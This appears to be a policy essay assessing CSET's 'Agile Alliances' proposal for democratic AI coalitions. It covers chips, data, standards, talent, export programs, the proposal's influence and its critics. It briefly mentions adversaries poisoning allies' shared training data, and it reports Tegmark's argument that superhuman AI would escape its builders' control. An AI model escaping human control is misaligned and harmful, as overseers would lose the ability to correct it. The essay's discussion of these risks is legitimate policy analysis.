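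Pooled data are also vulnerable, because an enemy could break into the network of the ally with the weakest security and corrupt the data that all the allies train on. Imbrie and colleagues anticipate some of this, and propose wargames to find out whether shared data would help allies resist such attacks or expose their weaknesses to one another. But they do not explain how to persuade governments to share the data.

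Common benchmarks would help even less with the problem of speed. Alliances make decisions by bargaining, and AI leaves less time for it. Lin-Greenberg gives the example of a system that detects a rival preparing to move its missile launchers out of their garrisons. The allies might disagree about what to do, and would have to resolve the disagreement before the launchers dispersed.

Differences in trust could make agreement harder still. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 13 percent of respondents in Japan and 25 percent in the United States trusted AI, compared with 43 percent in Turkey. The survey polled the public, so it is weak evidence of how commanders would behave. Public opinion may matter more through its effect on politics. Another survey found that 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and a German government could refuse to let an ally use them on its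 territory. Germany is an optimal partner for Initiative 6 and, by the report's count, hosts nine American bases.

In April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States, the members of the AUKUS security partnership, ran a trial in England in which their drones worked as a swarm to find military targets. The countries exchanged AI models and retrained them during flight. The trial came close to what "Agile Alliances" proposed in Initiative 6, though these three countries already share more intelligence with each other than almost any others do.

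NATO, with 32 members, instead bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir in 2025 for its operational command. The system grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone video, which Google left after its employees protested. Buying one product quickly gets officers from different countries working on the same system, but it also makes the alliance more dependent on an American supplier. Multinational software teams would have spread the expertise among member countries.

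### Research and talent

Initiative 7 would have the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and its foreign counterparts issue calls for research on complementary topics. The agencies would favor work that companies tend to neglect, such as methods for verifying that an AI system can safely control critical infrastructure. Initiative 8 would add workshops, fellowships and exchanges. Imbrie and colleagues argue that these would make the competition for researchers less zero-sum, because a country that loses someone to an ally still gains from that person's skills and contacts. That is plausible if researchers can move back and forth easily, so the plan depends heavily on visas.

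"Agile Alliances" misreads its own figures on which graduates move abroad. It says that science graduates in countries like Germany choose to stay at home, and concludes that short summer workshops may be the best way to build networks. But its table lists about 50,000 internationally mobile German graduates a year in science and technology, against about 200,000 science graduates in total. That ratio is the highest among the six optimal partners and about five times Britain's. If the table is right, Germans are good candidates for longer exchanges.

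"Agile Alliances" estimates that the United States and its allies account for nearly two-thirds of world research spending. This was probably still roughly right a few years later. NSF statistics for 2022 give the United States about 30 percent of the total and China about 27 percent, with American allies in Europe and Asia accounting for most of the rest. But total spending is a poor measure of cooperation, because companies do much of the spending and no government can direct it all. The paper's data on joint publications are more useful. The United States was the leading scientific partner of all six countries on the research list, but China was already second for Japan and South Korea.

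American policy has since made joint research harder. In May 2025 the National Institutes of Health, one of the agencies that Imbrie and colleagues wanted to lead the cooperation, stopped making new awards that passed money to foreign partners until it had a better way to track the funds. The White House also asked Congress to cut the NSF's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress kept most of the funding.

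The change in visa policy was more damaging to Initiative 8. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Indians receive about 70 percent of these visas, and India is the first country on the report's talent list. Universities probably won't pay the fee to hire junior researchers, though a large company may pay it for a star.

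Allies have pooled research money without the United States. Britain, Canada, South Korea and New Zealand joined the EU's research program, Horizon Europe, in whole or in part between 2023 and 2025. Horizon covers far more than AI, but it has the joint calls and common funding that Initiative 7 proposed. Canada, Australia and India also formed a technology alliance around the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20*. The report was right that allies would want to collaborate on research, but less right to assume that the United States would be at the center.

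### Common standards

Under Initiative 9, the United States and its allies would turn the broad OECD Principles into rules of conduct and technical standards for testing AI. They would also set up a permanent forum to coordinate their positions in international standards bodies, where China was already active. In the longer term, Imbrie and colleagues imagine a common AI market, with shared tests and certification for companies that support democratic values and privacy. This market would give other countries a commercial reason to follow the rules. An EU official told CSET that developing countries would be more inclined to follow the Western model if the West could show that AI could work while respecting privacy and fundamental rights.

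Every official surveyed was "extremely" or "very" interested in cooperating on norms and standards, the strongest response to any proposal. This proposal was also one of the easiest to support, because officials did not have to say which of their own rules they would give up.

The G7 governments made the first serious attempt in 2023 with the Japan-led Hiroshima process. They built on the OECD Principles and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. Among other things, companies should test their systems for risks before and after release, and report publicly on what the systems can and cannot do. In 2025 the OECD began publishing companies' voluntary reports on how they follow the code. Nobody certifies these reports, so a buyer cannot use them as proof that a system is safe. A common market would need independent tests that every member accepted.

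A network of government institutes has begun work on methods for such tests. The United States and nine other members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Five of the six optimal partners for Initiative 9 belong to it (Canada, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Japan), and the sixth, Ireland, is represented through the EU. In December 2025, the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain would coordinate the network, which also dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

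The network continued its technical work under its new name. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, completed in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, set up a model, score its answers and keep records. It also covers "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Two institutes can test the same model and get different scores if one gives it more time or better tools. If they follow the same method, each country has more reason to trust the other's results.

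The guidance is still far from creating a common market, because no government has promised to accept another's tests. The American member, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, may also be losing some independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. Other governments will be slower to rely on the center's results if they suspect political interference.

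Britain wants to take the subject to a larger group, the G20. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails": humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

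China, Russia and Saudi Arabia belong to the G20, so the compact would be closer to the technical talks with Chinese experts that Imbrie and colleagues recommend than to the democratic club proposed in Initiative 9. Getting agreement will be difficult even among allies. In September, under the American presidency, the G20 produced a very different text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Information Centre, 2026). It consists mainly of voluntary pledges to train and hire workers, and does not mention independent testing or human control.

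### Digital infrastructure for developing countries

Chinese phones, networks and computers sell well in poorer countries largely because they are cheap. Initiative 10 would offer an alternative through a network of governments, universities and development lenders. One model for the network was a partnership between USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and development labs at seven universities. Imbrie and colleagues wanted the systems to be open, secure and interoperable, and proposed a fund for privacy-preserving machine learning. They also wanted to train people in recipient countries so that those countries could make "sovereign and democratically accountable decisions" about AI.

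The survey showed that competing on privacy alone would be hard. Officials thought cost mattered more than privacy in international agreements on software contracts, but that privacy mattered more in those on data storage. Germany, Australia and the EU consistently leaned toward privacy, while Colombia and the Czech Republic leaned toward cost. Most of these officials represented rich countries, and governments with less money would presumably care even more about cost.

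The Trump administration froze most American foreign aid in January 2025 and closed USAID as an independent agency that July, moving what was left to the State Department. The university partnership also ended. These changes removed the American institution best placed to run Initiative 10 and much of the money for training officials abroad.

The US government now has a program to sell AI systems instead. It began with a July 2025 executive order. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export promotion agency, says the program should help ensure that the world's AI infrastructure runs on "American technology, standards, and values". Groups of companies assemble "full-stack" packages of chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications, which American officials offer to foreign buyers from what the Commerce Department calls a "menu". Simpson Thacher's legal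 memo *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) notes that the program excludes Chinese companies and technology, and that selected groups may get faster export license reviews.

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the summer of 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department chose 33 groups in November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.

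Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the program could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. A deal with Qatar five months later, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), illustrates their concern. It allows exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars to a country that is rich enough to buy them without help and is not a democracy. Imbrie and colleagues had in mind countries that could not afford Western technology and risked becoming dependent on China.

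Many of those countries can now get capable Chinese AI models for free, because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones in their share of recent downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, by about 17 percent to 16 percent. Close American partners use Chinese models too. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI program released a Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

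"Agile Alliances" predates this competition and treats Chinese technology mainly as a source of dependence. That description fits a telecom network that only its maker can maintain, but a government can run a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers, adapt it to local languages and keep it even if relations with Beijing break down. The model still needs chips and may carry over Chinese censorship or hidden security flaws that a small country would struggle to find. But in one important respect it leaves a government freer than an American service that the supplier can switch off and that runs on chips requiring an American license.

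The American program could still help poorer countries make their own choices. A government with a credible American offer can bargain with Huawei, and a good package may give it better security than it could build alone. The Commerce Department also plans "on-demand" groups, which would supply only the parts a particular buyer needs. These would suit a country better than a complete package if it wants American chips but its own choice of model.

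The resulting choices are democratically accountable only if a country has officials who can judge what they are buying, laws on how the police and other agencies may use it, and contracts that let it change suppliers. Imbrie and colleagues wanted democracies to pay for this kind of expertise through development aid. People running a sales program have little reason to provide it, especially since a better-informed customer might buy less.

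## Who took up the idea and who disputes it

Coalitions of democracies became a standard proposal in Washington's technology debate after 2020. "Agile Alliances" came early, but other research groups were making much the same case, so its influence is hard to measure. A citation shows that somebody used the paper, but a similar proposal is weaker evidence because people who go to the same meetings often have the same ideas. An author's move into a government job is also weaker evidence, because officials answer to superiors who have their own ideas.

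### The NSCAI's proposals

The best evidence that people in government used "Agile Alliances" is one footnote in the interim recommendations that the NSCAI published in October 2020. The footnote, in an annex on working with allies, cites two pages of the paper to support a narrow suggestion that Washington and its allies plan together how to fund chokepoint technologies, new materials and prototypes. The commission also had a connection to the paper through one of its members, CSET's Jason Matheny, whom Imbrie and colleagues thank in their acknowledgments for "critical support and valuable comments".

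The same annex recommends that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly restrict exports of lithography machines, which is the core of Initiative 3. The commission cites its own earlier work for this recommendation.

The NSCAI's draft final report of January 2021 uses other CSET research. Its chapter on protecting technology cites a study by Fedasiuk and Emily Weinstein, who found that two-thirds of the overseas professional associations that transfer technology to China were outside the United States, mostly in allied and partner countries. "Agile Alliances" had counted such associations much more crudely. The commission used the newer figure to argue for protecting research together with allies, which was also the aim of Initiative 1. Some of the ideas in "Agile Alliances" may therefore have reached the commission through Fedasiuk and Weinstein's better study.

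The NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order*, the summary of its final chapter on allies, overlaps much more with "Agile Alliances". It does not cite that paper, but it proposes an Emerging Technology Coalition with seven areas of work, most of which match the ten initiatives.

| Area of the proposed coalition | Closest initiative |
|---|---|
| Standards and norms | 9 |
| Joint research on AI and digital infrastructure | 7 |
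| Countering censorship, disinformation and illiberal surveillance | None, though it is the paper's general aim |
| Data sharing and privacy technology | 4 and 5 |
| Export controls, investment screening and research protection | 1, 2 and 3 |
| AI talent | 8 |
| Aid for democratic digital infrastructure | 10 |

The list omits only military interoperability (Initiative 6), which the commission covered separately in its proposals for NATO. But the list also covers nearly everything any government can do about technology. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published its own plan for allied cooperation in March 2020, one month after "Agile Alliances", so the two groups must have been writing at the same time. Without a citation, resemblance is the only link between the ten initiatives and the coalition.

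Some officials in CSET's survey complained that they did not know whom to call in Washington. The NSCAI also found that allies were regularly unsure which senior American official handled AI and other new technologies.

On chips, the commission stayed closer to Initiative 3 than the US government later did. Under the NSCAI draft, all three governments would by default have denied applications to ship advanced lithography machines to China. American companies could have kept selling high-end AI chips to China if they certified that the buyer would not use them for human rights abuses and reported the sales every quarter. The commission thought controls on general-purpose chips would probably fail because too many countries could make the chips. Less than two years later, the US government restricted AI chips on its own.

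The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Competitive Strategies for Democracy in the Age of AI*, another think tank paper, is much closer to "Agile Alliances" in its language. It repeats, almost word for word, the claim that an alliance-centered strategy beats any one country's attempt to build an AI sector alone. It also recommends exploiting hardware chokepoints. The wording is too close for coincidence and is evidence that the argument passed between think tanks, but it doesn't show what officials did with it.

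### Flexible groups or a standing alliance

In its October 2020 recommendations, the NSCAI called for a "coalition of coalitions", in which the State Department would assess about 30 existing forums, rank them, and use each for what it did best. This would avoid the delay of building new institutions and give allies credit for the ones they had already built. The commission also suggested starting with very small groups, such as the United States, India and Israel, which were already working together on 5G networks, and adding countries once the method had been shown to work. "Agile Alliances" similarly proposes choosing partners by goal.

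But the commission also wanted a general coalition of democracies, because it thought that no existing forum had quite the right members. Others put more weight on such a coalition. CNAS's *Forging an Alliance Innovation Base* (2020) proposes a "community of technology innovation and protection" anchored by the United States and its allies. It argues that China has so many scientists, so much data and so much research money that the United States cannot match it alone. *Common Code*, also from CNAS, sets out a framework for a technology alliance of democracies, and the Atlantic Council's *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* (2022) has a chapter on how to organize one. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which the NSCAI's chair, Eric Schmidt, founded to continue the commission's work, wants something similar. It says allies must go "beyond coordination" and make their industrial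 cooperation permanent.

The Biden administration mostly chose small groups. In 2021 it set up a Trade and Technology Council with the EU and a technology working group with Australia, India and Japan, and in 2022 it set up a technology partnership with India. The NSCAI had recommended something like each of these. The groups were quick to create but also easy to drop, and the council with the EU last met in April 2024.

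That seems to support the people who wanted a standing alliance, although formal membership does not stop a government from leaving. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends human rights on the internet. The NSCAI had put the coalition in its top category for American attention. Flexible groups are at least easy to rebuild.

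### What the authors did next

Of the paper's authors, Tarun Chhabra came closest to carrying out its ideas. He returned to the White House in January 2021 as the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and took part in the talks with the Dutch government about chipmaking equipment. He was still at the White House in October 2022, when the United States cut off China's supply of advanced AI chips, although Initiative 3 had aimed to keep China buying them. His career shows that one of the authors helped make policy, but it is poor evidence that the government was following the paper.

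In 2025 Chhabra became head of national security policy at Anthropic, an AI company. Anthropic has campaigned against selling advanced chips to China, an approach that also differs from the original plan in "Agile Alliances".

Imbrie advised the US ambassador to the United Nations on technology, then returned to Georgetown to teach. In *The New Fire* (2022), he and Ben Buchanan argue that AI does not inevitably favor autocracies and democracies can still decide how they use it. Buchanan later became the White House's special adviser on AI. Fedasiuk advised the State Department on China before joining the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Aiken stayed at CSET to lead its data science and research, and Chahal co-wrote a CSET study of AI cooperation among the United States, Australia, India and Japan. Matheny also worked in the Biden White House, and in 2022 he became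 head of RAND, a large research organization that does much of its work for the US government.

### Advanced AI as the prize

In 2020, Imbrie and colleagues treated AI as a wide range of useful applications. Many countries could contribute data, researchers or experience in writing rules. By 2024, some people proposing coalitions were thinking about AI systems that could outperform human experts at most intellectual work, and about who would build them first.

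O'Keefe (2024) models *Chips for Peace* on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. The United States and its democratic allies would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing its benefits widely (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and stopping nonmembers from undercutting the first two commitments. The third commitment depends largely on controlling chips. A country that slows its own developers for safety risks falling behind one that does not, so members can accept strict rules only if outsiders cannot easily overtake them. "Agile Alliances", by contrast, proposes using the chokepoints to give democracies leverage over China.

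Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more forceful version, which he called an "entente", in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chains, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the offer than holding out. Amodei took the term from a forthcoming paper by RAND, which Matheny was running at the time. The people involved belong to a small circle, but that doesn't mean the entente came from "Agile Alliances".

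Most allies have less to contribute in these plans, because training the most advanced models takes enormous computing power and American companies own much of it. CNAS (2025) expected access to computing to be decisive for American leadership, and argued for a US-led global AI ecosystem. A country with good universities and useful health data was an attractive partner in 2020, but in a contest over computing power it is more likely to be a customer or a site for data centers. The exceptions are the few places that make something the United States cannot replace, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The chip list from 2020 is therefore more relevant now than the other nine.

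In *Allies and partners*, written for an Atlantic Council commission, Scott and Pan (2026) still call for cross-border coalitions, compatible standards and shared public institutions. But they write that "decades-old norms and alliances are fraying".

### Surveillance and shared values

Critics of the coalition idea can point to the democracies' own record. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 51 percent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. Chinese companies supplied the technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Trade also ran in both directions. SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company, had American police departments among its clients until the US government blacklisted it in 2019. The NSCAI draft mentions reports that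 a supercomputer in Xinjiang, which China used for mass surveillance of Uyghurs, ran on American chips.

Feldstein recorded whether countries had the technology, and rich countries can afford more of it. He also thought autocracies were more likely to abuse it. A camera system that courts and newspapers can scrutinize is different from one that nobody may question. This is a good answer to the charge that democracies are just as bad, but it does not excuse their sales of the technology abroad, where their own courts have little say.

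A coalition would be more convincing if it restricted its own members' exports. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Britain and France, took a first step in March 2023 by jointly pledging to counter the misuse of commercial spyware. Israel was not among them, although the company behind Pegasus, the best-known spyware, is Israeli. "Agile Alliances" lists Israel as an optimal partner for Initiative 3.

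A related complaint is that "like-minded" often just means useful. CSET's list of candidates includes Gulf monarchies, and the NSCAI recommended that the United States negotiate formal AI cooperation agreements with Vietnam, a one-party communist state, as well as with Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

Defenders can reply that security alliances have always made such compromises. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949. A group that wants to stop chip smuggling also needs the countries the chips pass through, whatever their politics. This reply defends a coalition against China, but anyone who makes it has to give up the claim that the members share democratic values. The United States could avoid this problem by choosing partners for each goal. It could work with a Gulf state on smuggling and leave it out of a group that writes rules for police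 surveillance. For that to work, officials would have to stop describing both groups as democratic.

### Whether a coalition speeds up the race

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei within days in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Tegmark argues that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than humans, so a coalition of democracies that built it first would lose control of it just as surely as China would, and would gain nothing by winning the race. He wants the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to do the same. Meanwhile, both could develop "tool AI", meaning controllable systems built for particular tasks.

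Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, questions whether there was a race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he finds little evidence that China's government was rushing to build superintelligence and more evidence that it was concentrating on using AI across the economy. He argues that Americans who insist China is racing may persuade it to start, and that such warnings make an agreement between the two countries harder to reach.

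The usual reply is that China could change course faster than democracies could respond. A coalition with a comfortable lead could also slow down when its models looked dangerous, whereas two evenly matched rivals could not. This is a serious argument, but it works only if the leader gives up some of its lead for safety. Amodei's entente depends on building quickly, and the companies inside the coalition would still compete with one another. O'Keefe's plan is less vulnerable to Tegmark's criticism because its members have to regulate themselves. But if Tegmark is right that no one can control such systems, those rules would have to forbid building them.

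The problem was milder for "Agile Alliances", which did not propose a race to superintelligence and favored technical talks with China. But later proposals adopted the competitive parts of its argument much more readily than the cooperative ones.

### Allies who would rather not depend on Washington

Many governments do not want to join either side. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, Australia and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. The declaration had no legal force, so signing it committed governments to little, but even the countries that CSET had ranked as the best partners did not all follow the United States.

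Canada has gone further. In January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney made a trade deal in Beijing and then told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should act together. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the giant cloud computing companies. Carney still wanted a democratic coalition, but not one run by Washington.

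A flexible design can accommodate much of this. Under the 2020 plan, Canada could share research money and work on standards without joining the chip controls, and no country had to break with China altogether. But American policy has moved toward exclusive arrangements, such as the export packages that leave out Chinese technology.

Dependence on the United States is harder to avoid. American technology rules already heavily affected allies. According to the NSCAI draft, Japan accounted for 14 of the 94 foreign investments that companies had to report to CFIUS in 2019, Canada for 12 and Britain for 11, compared with 3 for China. The commission wanted new reporting requirements to apply only to investors from China, Russia and other countries of special concern.

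Since then, allies have had more serious reasons to worry. In March 2025, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine while it was at war. That May, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after American sanctions. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court, which later decided to replace the company's office software with a German product. In January 2026, President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. They included Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands, all optimal partners. He dropped the threat within days, but governments will still take it into account when deciding where to run their hospitals' AI systems.

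CSET's *An Alliance-Centered Approach to AI*, a short version of the 2020 argument, warned that the United States might let its alliances become a "wasting asset". The warning was mainly about neglect, and the paper did not cover what would happen if allies came to see the United States itself as a supplier that might cut them off.

The reply to concerns about dependence on the United States is that allies have few good alternatives. Europe and Canada cannot soon replace American chips and cloud services, and relying on China would be riskier for most of them. American AI companies also depend on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. That gives some allies bargaining power, but Canada, Britain and Germany, which together fill 23 of the 60 places on the partner lists, have much less. Imbrie and colleagues wanted the United States to act as a "systems integrator"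 that fits its partners' contributions together. They advised Washington to manage the risks of dependence by diversifying its partnerships, and its allies are now doing the same.
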